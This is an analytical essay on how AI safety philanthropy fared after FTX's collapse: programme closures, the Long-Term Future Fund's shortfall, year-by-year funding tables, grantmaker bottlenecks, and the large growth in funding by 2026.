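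In early 2023 the organisers asked Open Philanthropy to replace the FTX money, and it declined. Ellen thought his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting companies trying to build AGI had not helped. Habryka, who considered the camp for LTFF, said he was unexcited by almost all of that edition's research projects and the people leading them, and had thought about funding only the few he liked.

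Supporters of the camp replied that it was extremely cheap. One former participant guessed that it cost a fiftieth as much as MATS, which is plausible given the organisers' figures. A full edition, with three staff and stipends for 160 people, would cost $313,000, or about $2,000 a person. A minimal edition would cost $58,000, or less than $400 a person if it served 150 people, as the volunteers' edition did. MATS's $35,000 a person is about 18 to 90 times as much. The camp would therefore have to achieve only a small fraction as much per person to be equally good value, though MATS is a full-time programme with housing and well-known mentors.

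FTX therefore caused the camp's crisis, but the camp might have recovered sooner if the remaining funders had rated its projects more highly. Ellen reported on Manifund that private donations had eventually let the organisers start preparing a tenth edition, and that they had found money for their back pay and for that edition's salaries.

### Other closures

AI Safety Support had received $200,000 each from the Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $25,000 from EA Funds, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. The person who ran it called its closure a pause. Lack of funding was one reason, but not the only one, and the announcement was explicitly not a request for money. The Future Fund had supplied nearly half of the money in those grants, so its failure very likely made new funding harder to find. The Australian charity of the same name stayed open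 and continued to host other projects.

The Atlas Fellowship had relied on the Future Fund even more. By July 2022 it had received $5 million from Open Philanthropy and $5 million from the Future Fund, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. That summer it hosted 111 students from 18 countries. For 2023 it cut the scholarship from $50,000 to $10,000, which would save $4 million a year for a class of 100.

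Open Philanthropy continued to support Atlas after FTX failed. It gave another $1.8 million, apparently in December 2022, and Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship — General Support (2023)* (2023) records $2 million more the following April. Co-founder Jonas Vollmer wrote in the closing letter, Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), that he had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but that the changed "funding landscape" was unlikely to support this. He also admitted that the programme had achieved less than he initially hoped, and said that he and other staff wanted to work on making advanced AI safe.

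The letter does not mention FTX, but losing one of the fellowship's two main funders must have been a large part of the change Vollmer described. But the lack of money explains only why Atlas could not grow. Vollmer could have kept it at its existing size if the results had been better, and his third reason has more to do with the rapid progress of AI in 2023 than with any funder.

The clearest case of a cancellation caused by FTX was the Future Fellowship. The MIT Media Lab (2022) had announced that the fellowship, paid for by the Future Fund, would cover students' tuition and living costs and give them $25,000 a year for research. On 16 November 2022 the lab said that the fellowship would not go ahead in 2023–24 because FTX had gone bankrupt and the fund's team had resigned. The fellowship was for projects that would help humanity flourish in the long run, and was not specifically about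 AI.

There is less evidence of cuts to student AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy later closed its programme for funding university groups, but it handed most of the AI safety groups over to Kairos, another field-building organisation, explaining that it preferred to move small grants programmes elsewhere when it could. The administrator changed some time after the shock, and this should not count as one of the 2023 cuts.

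The effect on conferences is harder still to assess, because an event that was never scheduled leaves no record. In his mid-2023 appeal, Habryka listed a big AI alignment conference among the things Lightcone might spend money on. When a reader offered him a web domain for it, he replied that the conference was only an example of something Lightcone had considered. Lightcone might have held it if FTX had survived, but saying that FTX's collapse cancelled it would overstate the evidence.

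Field-building organisations also run out of money in ordinary times. *Arkose is Closing* describes a group that held introductory calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, then closed for lack of funding. Its calls began more than a year after FTX failed, so a closure for lack of funding is not enough to show that FTX was to blame.

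### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

MATS participants who wanted to continue their research after the summer often applied to LTFF. MATS also offered a four-month extension, and outside funding, typically from LTFF or Open Philanthropy, was an important factor in who got a place. A shortage of money at LTFF could therefore end a research project that MATS had already paid to start. LTFF had also granted MATS $316,000 in June 2022. A year later, a grant of that size would have used almost a third of the fund's reserves.

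LTFF raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because there was less money for longtermist work overall. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. They applied the new bar to the scores fund managers had given those grants, so the estimate is right only if managers' scoring stayed consistent.

Even with the higher bar, the fund spent an average of about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870.53 left, roughly one month's spending. It wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year, and meanwhile it put on hold about 40% of the grants that cleared the bar, starting with the weakest.

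Of every 100 grants like those LTFF made in early 2022, 72 would have cleared the new bar. If 40% of those then went on hold, 43 would have received money straight away. This suggests that the two changes together left more than half of the people LTFF would once have funded facing a rejection or a wait. The estimate is rough, because the applications in 2023 may not have been as good as those in 2022.

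Demand for LTFF grants was rising at the same time, from an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Much of this growth came before FTX failed, so the collapse cannot explain all of it. Some of the later applicants had probably lost Future Fund money, and others may have become interested in AI safety after ChatGPT came out, but LTFF did not publish a breakdown.

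The shortage also raised the question of how much to pay each person. Habryka, an LTFF fund manager and the head of Lightcone, usually set stipends about 30% below what the recipient could earn in industry. He wanted to pay enough to keep talented people, but not so much that it attracted applicants who liked the idea of a salary with little supervision. LTFF had approved a year-long stipend of $220,000 for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner but had not yet paid it when Bergal and colleagues wrote their report.

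After FTX's collapse, Habryka wondered whether the fund should pay everyone much less. It would lose some good researchers, but it could support more people and would cope better with another shock. He was undecided. He thought the new public interest in AI risk might bring in more money, or bring in more researchers and so lower the going rate.

### Separating from Open Philanthropy

LTFF chose this moment to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy. It got almost half its money from Open Philanthropy, and some of the same people worked at both, so applicants gained little from having LTFF as a second funder. Asya Bergal, who chaired LTFF, also worked at Open Philanthropy, and she planned to step down as chair by the end of October.

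But to become independent, the fund had to replace about 45% of its income. If its income in 2022 was close to the roughly $9 million it gave away, Open Philanthropy had been providing about $4 million a year. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 that small donors gave over the next six months, up to a total of $3.5 million.

If the limit applied to Open Philanthropy's own share, small donors had to give $1.75 million, or about $292,000 a month, to get the full amount. The table compares LTFF's spending of $1 million a month with what it would have received.

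| Small donors give each month | Open Philanthropy adds | Total | Monthly shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| $292,000 | $583,000 | $875,000 | $125,000 |
| $292,000, after the match ends | Nothing | $292,000 | $708,000 |

In the best case, the reserve would have covered the shortfall for all six months. If donors gave only $100,000 a month, the reserve would have lasted about six weeks. Open Philanthropy was offering nearly as much over six months as it had given in a normal year, but LTFF could not count on getting it. One fund manager thought that if the fund could expect only about $100,000 a month from then on, it would have to consider shrinking or shutting down. It would also struggle to recruit a new chair without knowing how much money that person could give away.

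Donors had to decide how much the match was really worth, because Open Philanthropy would presumably have spent the money on something else. Suppose a dollar spent by Open Philanthropy does *v* times as much good as a dollar spent by LTFF. Each dollar donated then does as much good as

1 + 2(1 − *v*)

dollars given to LTFF without a match. A donor who thought Open Philanthropy's other grants were 90% as good would put this at $1.20. One who thought they were only 10% as good would put it at $2.80. Both figures are below the $3 that LTFF would actually receive.

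Some readers suspected that Open Philanthropy was leaving because LTFF no longer met its higher bar. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds thought that Open Philanthropy's past grants and matching offer were some evidence that it still valued the fund. Neither side's evidence is very strong. Open Philanthropy could have thought well of LTFF and still preferred to choose its own grants, now that fewer other funders were sharing the work.

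Parikh also tried to estimate how urgent the shortage was. He guessed that $100 given immediately was as useful to LTFF as $140 three months later, or about $350 after six months, when the match would have ended. Because the match turned an immediate $100 into $300, this last figure implies that he valued a dollar the fund received immediately only about 17% more than one it received six months later. The fund expected more donations in December, and he seems to have thought the worst would be over by then.

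One reader doubted the three-month figure. The reader argued that if money was that scarce, LTFF should pay researchers for a few months at a time, start 14 projects instead of 10, and pay the rest when more donations arrived. Fund managers replied that a one-year grant was already precarious for someone without an employer. They said researchers with only three months' money would spend much of that time looking for another job, and some would leave for universities or companies.

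## How quickly the money returned, 2023 to 2024

In the first half of 2023, while LTFF was running out of money, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) held its largest grant round up to then. SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists awards totalling about $20.7 million, more than SFF had given in all of 2022. Nearly all of the money went to organisations, in awards averaging about $690,000, so the round did little to help students whose grants LTFF had just put on hold.

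Whether funding recovered depends on the measure. Total spending on AI safety had returned to its 2022 level by 2024 at the latest, and probably in 2023. At the end of 2024, funding was probably still lower than in 2022 relative to the number of people and projects that deserved it. Someone with no employer and no track record probably also still had a worse chance of getting a small grant than in 2022.

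### Funding by year

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts AI safety funding in 2024 at $111.2 million. The table lists the overview's figures alongside earlier ones from the funders.

| Funder | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, all AI safety | – | – | $46M | $63.6M | Grants awarded, some lasting several years |
| Open Philanthropy, technical research only | Well under $25M | $25M | $25M by mid-October | – | Grants recommended |
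| Future Fund | – | $32M | – | – | Commitments up to August |
| SFF | $13M* | $12M* | $30M | $13.2M | Grants recommended |
| LTFF | – | $5M* | $4.3M | $4M | Grants made |
| US National Science Foundation | – | – | $10M | $10M | Announced budget, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy |
| OpenAI's fast grants | – | – | – | $9.9M | Grants to outside researchers |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | – | $5M | Estimate from announced programmes |
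| AI Safety Fund, from several AI companies | – | – | – | $3M | Estimated funding |
| Two gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $19.6M | – | – | – | Money received |
| Manifund and others | – | – | – | $2.5M | Estimated funding |

(A dash means that the funder gave nothing or that there is no comparable figure. The starred figures are rough. For SFF they assume that AI safety received two thirds of each round, as it did in 2024, and they use the round totals in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.)

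None of these figures includes what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers. The *Overview* estimates this at $32 million a year for four companies, based on a guess at the size of each safety team multiplied by about twice the typical salary. The estimate ranges from $19 million to $54 million, a spread of $35 million, which is more than the Future Fund gave to AI safety in total.

Open Philanthropy's two rows overlap, and only the narrower one covers 2022. It also provides a useful check. Ajeya Cotra put the organisation's technical AI safety grants at about $25 million in 2022, and had recommended a similar amount by mid-October 2023. If she kept up that pace, the 2023 total was about $30 million. With the narrower figure for both years, the comparison looks like this:

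| | 2022, as promised | 2022, less unpaid Future Fund grants | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical only | $25M | $25M | $30M |
| Future Fund | $32M | $15M | $0 |
| SFF | $12M | $12M | $30M |
| LTFF | $5M | $5M | $4M |
| National Science Foundation | $0 | $0 | $10M |
| Total | $74M | $57M | $74M |

The middle column subtracts the $17 million that the Future Fund probably left unpaid. By this estimate, funders gave about as much in 2023 as they had promised in 2022, and 30% more than they had actually paid. The totals could easily be off by $10 million in either direction. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the common view that AI safety funding collapsed in 2023, although that view fits many applicants' experience.

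On the wider definition, the total for 2023 was about $90 million, so the 2024 total was nearly a quarter higher. The table also shows SFF's grants falling by more than half in 2024, which is probably misleading. The *Overview* found $19.86 million of SFF grants for all causes that year, but a copy of SFF's front page on Longterm Wiki gives $41 million, up from $33 million in 2023. If two thirds of that $41 million, or about $27 million, went to AI safety, the total for 2024 was about $125 million.

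A reader of the *Overview* had projected even more for 2024, a total of $189 million, including $30 million from AI companies and $20 million from the British government. The reader expected $137 million from the five funders on both lists, but the *Overview* later counted $96 million. The projection was proportionally furthest off for the Future of Life Institute, which the reader put at $30 million and the *Overview* at $5 million. Another reader had objected at the time that the institute did not seem to know how to spend its money.

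By contrast, longtermist funding was 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022 after inflation, according to comments on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) that used its figures. The compilation's sources exclude the Future Fund, so the true fall should be larger. However, the category also covers biosecurity and other risks, and AI's share of it was growing. The compilation also relied on Open Philanthropy's public database, which was missing many recent grants. After readers pointed this out, *Historical EA funding data* was updated with new data and withdrew its conclusion that effective altruist funding as a whole was declining.

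Public databases are a weak basis for precise claims about these years. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, warned that Open Philanthropy's database was becoming less accurate because it generally left out grants that the organisation recommended to other donors. The database introduced in *Announcing Trace* lists more than 700 funders of AI safety and related work, many times the number in the *Overview*, but some of its entries are also estimates.

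### More money, but more applicants

The best evidence on how fast demand for funding was growing comes from Open Philanthropy's review of 2023. Open Philanthropy estimated that the number of opportunities above its funding bar had been rising by about 50% a year across all its work on global catastrophic risks, the new name for its longtermist portfolio. The growth came from an increase in the number of people working on these risks, and it showed early signs of slowing.

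If spending stays flat while the number of good projects grows by 50%, the money available for each project falls by a third. Something like this probably happened in 2023, when Open Philanthropy said its grantmaking for catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet". Its AI safety grants rose by 38% in 2024, still less than 50%, so the money per good project would have fallen by about 40% over the two years. If the number of projects grew by only 25% a year, the fall would have been about 12%. Both estimates exclude the Future Fund, which paid for some of these projects in 2022 and none afterwards.

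LTFF's records show the same squeeze on individuals. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), in *December 2021*, Bergal and colleagues and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, cover three periods in a row:

| Period | Grants paid per month | Average grant | Acceptance rate | Average grant × acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2021 | 6 | $61,000 | 54% | $33,000 |
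| January 2022 to April 2023 | 20 | $37,000 | 50% | $19,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 13 | $38,000 | 24% | $9,000 |

(The acceptance rates leave out applications that the fund rejected at first glance.)

The last column shows roughly how much an average serious applicant could expect to get. That amount halved after April 2023, almost entirely because LTFF rejected a larger share of applications, since the average grant hardly changed. Much of the earlier fall, between 2021 and 2022, came from a shift to smaller grants, and most of it happened before FTX failed.

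These are averages over all serious applicants, and some of the newer applicants may not have deserved a grant. LTFF's managers attributed the lower acceptance rate mainly to their own shortage of money, but also thought they were getting more spam. Spam can't explain much of the change, because the table excludes applications the fund rejected at first glance, and their share fell from about 25% in the middle period to 19% in the last one. The quality of the remaining applications would have had to fall by half to account for the lower acceptance rate.

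### When grantmakers are scarcer than money

Cotra wrote in the autumn of 2023 that she kept hearing how tight funding was. She agreed that many good projects were going unfunded, but she attributed this to a shortage of people to assess them. She thought Open Philanthropy could easily double its technical AI safety grants, or more, if it had the staff.

Applicants can't easily tell a shortage of money from a shortage of grantmakers. Suppose 150 groups apply to a rich funder in a year, and 60 of them deserve a grant. The funder has one grantmaker, who can investigate 50 applications. If she picks them at random, she will find about 20 of the 60. The other 40 get a refusal or no reply, as they would if the money had run out. Doubling the budget wouldn't help them, but a second grantmaker could investigate another 50 applications and find about 20 more deserving groups.

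LTFF needed money and Open Philanthropy needed staff, so the remedies were different. LTFF had about one month's money left in July 2023 and could have made more grants almost immediately if it had received more donations. Open Philanthropy's assets were growing again, but Cotra worked alone on technical AI safety until October, while the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each and the field-building team had eight. She had not had time to get to know academics who might move into safety research or to review what earlier large grants had achieved.

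New organisations had the hardest time getting funding. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start a research group than for funding the same person to retrain or do a PhD, because young groups with inexperienced founders had often run into complications. Staff had no settled policy on such grants, so each one took a lot of senior staff time, their scarcest resource. A founder whom the Future Fund would have backed in a week in 2022 might wait months in 2023 to learn whether anyone could review the proposal.

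Favaloro, who later set up a second technical grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had limited its giving too much. But he added that when staff looked for what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. In the example above, perhaps 25 of the 150 groups would deserve money, and a second grantmaker would find only about eight more. The two explanations are partly connected, because a professor who has never heard from a funder is unlikely to have a proposal ready.

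The *Overview* suggests a third bottleneck, a shortage of leaders and mentors. It cites the training programme MATS, which accepted about 60 of 460 applicants in summer 2023, and reasons that talent was plentiful and that money must have been sufficient too, since the programme cost less than $1 million. In fact, Open Philanthropy alone gave about $1.7 million for that cohort, and MATS still limited its numbers because it was short of money. Mentors may well have been scarce, but the MATS example does not show that funding was sufficient.

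Events in 2024 support Cotra's explanation. Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 staff to nearly 150 that year, across all causes, and its AI teams began inviting applications on particular subjects. According to Berger, the technical team spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. That is as much as Open Philanthropy had spent on all technical AI safety research in 2022. The governance team issued its first open call, and the field-building team issued two. The money seems to have been available all along for people who could be found and assessed, though the $25 million programme for testing agents did not fund alignment theory.

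### The new channels of 2023 and 2024

While Open Philanthropy was hiring, other people tried to get money to applicants by different routes.

| Date | Source | Sum announced | Sum given or recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | UK Foundation Model Taskforce | £100M | Not mainly a grantmaker |
| May 2023 | Nonlinear Network | None; about 50 funders | No published total |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $5M | $9.6M |
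| 2023 and 2024 | US National Science Foundation | $20M | $10M counted for 2024 |
| 25 October 2023 | AI Safety Fund | $10M | $3M counted for 2024 |
| 14 December 2023 | OpenAI's fast grants | $10M | $9.9M counted for 2024 |
| From 2023 | Manifund's regrants | – | About $3.1M by spring 2025 |

The British money was by far the largest sum. At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was about $127 million, more than the *Overview*'s 2024 total for all funders combined. But the taskforce, which became the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, was a government body with its own staff and programme, so it gave researchers a new place to work but did much less for those who needed grants. It was also unclear how many years the money was meant to cover. Adding the full sum to the 2023 figures, which would show AI safety funding more than doubling within a year of FTX's failure, would therefore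 overstate how much grant money had returned.

Some applicants knew of only one or two funders and gave up after a single rejection, while people earning to give told Nonlinear that they could not find projects to support. The Nonlinear Network therefore offered to show one application to about 50 funders (Nonlinear, 2023). Applicants could paste in an application they had already sent elsewhere and ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to a few million.

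Nonlinear had tested the idea after FTX's collapse by sharing emergency applications with around 30 donors, who together gave roughly $500,000. Nonlinear guessed that this was possibly ten times what it would have raised without sharing them.

One commenter worried that sending every application to everyone would use up even more of grantmakers' scarce time, and that each donor might leave a good project for the other 49 to fund. Another had heard from big funders that they were already funding everything in AI safety that deserved it. Others replied that large funders missed many small or unusual projects, because a $10,000 grant can take almost as much work as a $200,000 one. They added that newcomers can get stuck because each funder asks why nobody else has funded the project yet. These replies fit LTFF's and Cotra's accounts better than the big funders' claim does.

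Lightspeed Grants did the most for individuals in 2023. Like the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), it got most of its money from Jaan Tallinn. It planned to give away $5 million in its first round but recommended $9.6 million in 95 awards, which SFF published alongside its own. The median award was about $55,000, two thirds were for less than $100,000, and one was for $1,000. Many went to named people for a few months' research.

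Lightspeed was a new programme, but it is less clear how much of its money was new. Tallinn was the largest donor to both the Lightspeed and SFF rounds, and many of the same people applied to both. SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions and took them into account to avoid giving anyone too much by accident. SFF's recommendations that half-year came to $9.2 million, at the low end of what it had expected to give. Some of Lightspeed's $9.6 million may therefore have been money that SFF would otherwise have given. Still, independent researchers had a much better chance with Lightspeed, since SFF did not usually fund individuals.

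Manifund revived the Future Fund's regranting system on a small scale. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants totaling $5.1 million by mid-2026. Excluding the cycle that began in spring 2025, the total was $3.1 million across about 185 grants, averaging $17,000. These were much the same kind of grant as before, but they added up to about a tenth of what the Future Fund's regrantors had used in less than four months.

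### What brought the money back

The recovery in Open Philanthropy's assets did little to fill the gap in 2023, though it made later growth easier to afford. By the time Open Philanthropy reviewed 2023, it had regained about half of what it lost in 2022, largely because Meta's shares recovered. But its technical AI safety grants rose by only about $5 million in 2023, and its total spending on catastrophic risks barely changed. One of the four people who set its overall budget also wrote that it had not spent all it theoretically could in 2022.

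Most of the replacement money that year came from SFF. On the estimates above, its AI safety grants rose by $18 million, and the National Science Foundation added $10 million. Together with Open Philanthropy's $5 million, these increases about equaled the $32 million the Future Fund had promised the year before.

Tallinn was an existing donor whose giving did not depend on Meta. He had already doubled the budgets for SFF's fast grants after FTX failed, so part of his increase was probably a response to the collapse. SFF's second donor in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, provided about $1.5 million of that year's second round. The institute still had ample funds from a very large cryptocurrency gift it received in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

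ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and its effects are easiest to see in money from governments and companies. In 2024, AI companies' AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's fast grants together provided about $13 million for outside safety research. AI companies had not pooled money for such research on this scale before 2023. The British taskforce is another example of ChatGPT's effect. The science foundation's programme is a less certain one, because Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of it and had been building up the field since 2015.

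The attention ChatGPT attracted also brought in more applicants. Cotra thought large numbers of technical people had recently become much more interested in AI safety, which left her with more proposals to assess and no extra time to assess them. ChatGPT therefore probably helped total funding recover but reduced funding per applicant.

New private donors mattered less in these two years than people hoped. Across all causes, donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and the largest joint project was a $104 million fund to reduce lead poisoning. In AI safety, the Navigation Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, was starting to make larger grants. LTFF's small donors, however, gave enough to claim all the matching funds Open Philanthropy had offered.

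Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for funding partly to avoid "the rashness and profligacy" of some grants from the FTX era. A year later, it had recovered half of its losses and planned to roughly double its spending in this area over the next few years, but it decided to keep the higher bar. A project that barely qualified in early 2022 could still be rejected in 2024, even though total funding was higher.

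### Who still found 2024 tight

LTFF's bar for grants peaked around September 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, it had fallen by the spring of 2024 to roughly its early 2023 level. The fund had already raised the bar once by early 2023 because of the shortage that followed FTX's collapse, so applicants still faced a higher bar than in 2022.

Some people also lost months waiting for a reply. In a comment on the Long-Term Future Fund's report, one applicant said they had applied at the end of April 2023, emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised for missing the emails. A salaried academic can wait that long, but someone between grants may have taken another job by then.

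Small grants were not an obvious place to cut spending, because some supported research that was published. LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical AI safety project, which became a published test of whether models follow instructions in unfamiliar situations. It gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months while he worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Smith and his colleagues published a method for finding understandable features in language models, and Anthropic published similar research at around the same time. Linch Zhang, who was by then working full-time on LTFF, believed Anthropic had later hired some of the independent interpretability researchers the fund had supported. A senior researcher told him he was overrating the independent work compared with Anthropic's. The fund saw enough new money and jobs in interpretability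 that it raised its bar for grants in that subject and encouraged applicants to try others.

Money for field-building was also slow to return. Excluding FTX, grants for effective altruism infrastructure, including the programmes that bring people into AI safety, rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy's field-building grants for catastrophic risks tripled from 2021 to 2022, then fell in 2023 to twice their 2021 level. Although more money was available in 2023 than in 2021, programmes that had planned their growth in 2022 faced a sharp cut.

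LTFF expected to spend $8.4 million in 2024, but the *Overview* counted only $5.4 million. At the end of 2024, MATS and a fellowship for journalists covering AI could both have taken on more fellows with more money, and Non-trivial, which works with high school students, was $1 million short. Arkose received $683,000 in SFF's record 2023 round but ran out of funders in 2025.

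## Whether the shock changed the field for good, 2025 to 2026

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $352 million to AI safety, eleven times the total the Future Fund had ever promised the field. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected that year's commitments to pass $1 billion.

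The 2024 figure suggests that funding recovered more than public records showed. The *Overview* found only $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Replacing that with $168 million raises the field's 2024 total from $111 million to about $216 million. Funding has clearly grown since 2024, but its growth between 2022 and 2024 is uncertain because the two counts may define AI safety differently and nobody seems to have revised the 2022 figures in the same way.

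### Who pays now

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, gives these rough figures from mid-2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |
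| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| AISTOF, Manifund, BlueDot Impact and LTFF | $19M | $23M |
| Total | $554M | $1,793M |

(The last row of funders assumes that AISTOF and LTFF give the same amount in both years. Some money appears twice, because a few of these funders give to one another.)

Much of the 2026 column is guesswork. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, appears to have moved about $177 million by June, and the full-year estimate doubles that. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million of grants, but its programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

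Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supplied most of the replacement money in 2023 but has hardly grown since. It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. For 2026, it planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, of which $6 million to $12 million was probably for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. That leaves $14 million to $28 million for everything else, so AI may get less from SFF than in 2025.

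The bulletin's list leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. The *Overview*'s estimate of $32 million a year for four companies is almost certainly far too low now, since Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees. But outside researchers can usually get company money only by taking a job there. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

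Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually give more than every funder in the table, but so far they have only promised most of this money. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the seven founders' pledge to donate 80% of their equity at $112 billion, based on the November 2026 IPO price. If 1% of that reached AI safety, it would roughly match what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Pollard's only example of an imminent gift from a founder was to Trump Accounts, an American savings scheme for children.

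About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme that matches their donations of shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The new fund's 5% of Anthropic's stock would be worth $75 billion at the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, but the fund needs stockholders' approval and will belong to the company. As an example of how it might use the money, Anthropic mentioned helping with AI's effects on the labour market, not supporting outside safety groups.

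The field has far more money than it had in 2022, and might soon have much more. People in the field still often say that FTX's collapse changed it permanently. Four versions of that claim are specific enough to check.

### Dependence on one funder

FTX's collapse removed the only AI safety funder about as large as Open Philanthropy. If the field has depended on one funder ever since, Open Philanthropy's share of total funding should have jumped in 2023 and stayed high.

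| Year | Share from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34% | Its technical grants only, with the Future Fund's promises counted |
| 2022 | 60% | The same, without the Future Fund |
| 2023 | 41% | Its technical grants only |
| 2023 | 51% | All its AI safety grants |
| 2024 | 57% | All its AI safety grants in public records |
| 2024 | 78% | The same total, with Coefficient's later figure |
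| 2025 | 72% | The bulletin's estimates |
| 2026 | 56% | The bulletin's forecasts |

Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding rose, but less than it would have from the loss of the Future Fund alone, because SFF and the US National Science Foundation gave more in 2023. The larger increase came in 2024 and 2025, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) increased its giving much faster than anyone else. If a surviving Future Fund had given AI safety $100 million in 2025, Coefficient would still have supplied 61% of the money.

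Dependence also matters because a funder can change its priorities, as grantees found in June 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it was leaving several small areas and by default would not expand into new causes in the near term. The areas it was leaving included research on whether digital minds could matter morally, work on wild animals and invertebrates, and support for the rationality community around LessWrong. The cuts amounted to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any focus area.

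Good Ventures said it had grown too quickly for its leaders to engage properly with everything it funded. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. For comparison, 5% of the $650 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022 would be about $32 million, as much as the Future Fund promised to AI safety. A group that worked only in one of the abandoned areas could suddenly lose its main donor, however good its research was.

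By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider funding work on digital minds again. Two donors had closed the subject's biggest source of money for about sixteen months and then reopened it. Their decisions would have affected a field with several large funders much less.

It is harder to say whether FTX caused the withdrawal. Good Ventures did not mention it. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast that its hosts admit is one-sided, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which restricted what Open Philanthropy could support. By his account, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, since staff had few chances to argue for exceptions. Habryka is not a neutral witness, because he runs Lightcone, which lost funding as a result of the change. His dates fit a delayed reaction to FTX,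 but they fit a reaction to the fight over OpenAI's board in November 2023 at least as well.

Moskovitz had seen FTX's arrival as a sign that the field was gaining more funders, and by his own account he became preoccupied again with the field's dependence on him once FTX was gone. That is decent evidence that the collapse mattered to him. But Berger explained in 2025 that Good Ventures was also approaching the rate of spending its founders had planned for, so Open Philanthropy would have had reason to look for other donors even if FTX had survived.

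The best objection to the claim is that the field was already dependent in 2021. The Future Fund operated for less than nine months, and its failure mostly put the field back where it had been. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient conceded in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. If Longview and the OpenAI Foundation give as much as the bulletin predicts, that share will have fallen considerably within a year.

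### Fast money for unproven people

In 2022, a law student could get a regrant in 24 hours. Four years later, Coefficient approved $10 million within 12 days of first talking to Jacob Tsimerman, who wanted to start an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. But Tsimerman is a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Fast money clearly exists again, but whether people without a record can get it still needs testing.

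One reason to think they can't is the decline in giving by LTFF, the fund that independent researchers relied on. According to the bulletin, it gives about $3 million a year, down from roughly $5 million for AI safety in 2022, and payments may be late while the fund is in transition. SFF still requires independent researchers to have a host charity. Its full grant rounds take six to eight months, though most organisations get a speculation grant within a month of approval.

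Coefficient has moved towards larger grants, and made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they closed an open call for proposals because they needed the time to seek out founders for organisations that did not yet exist, though they would rather have done both. An open call is often the only way in for newcomers, because grantmakers don't seek out people they have never heard of.

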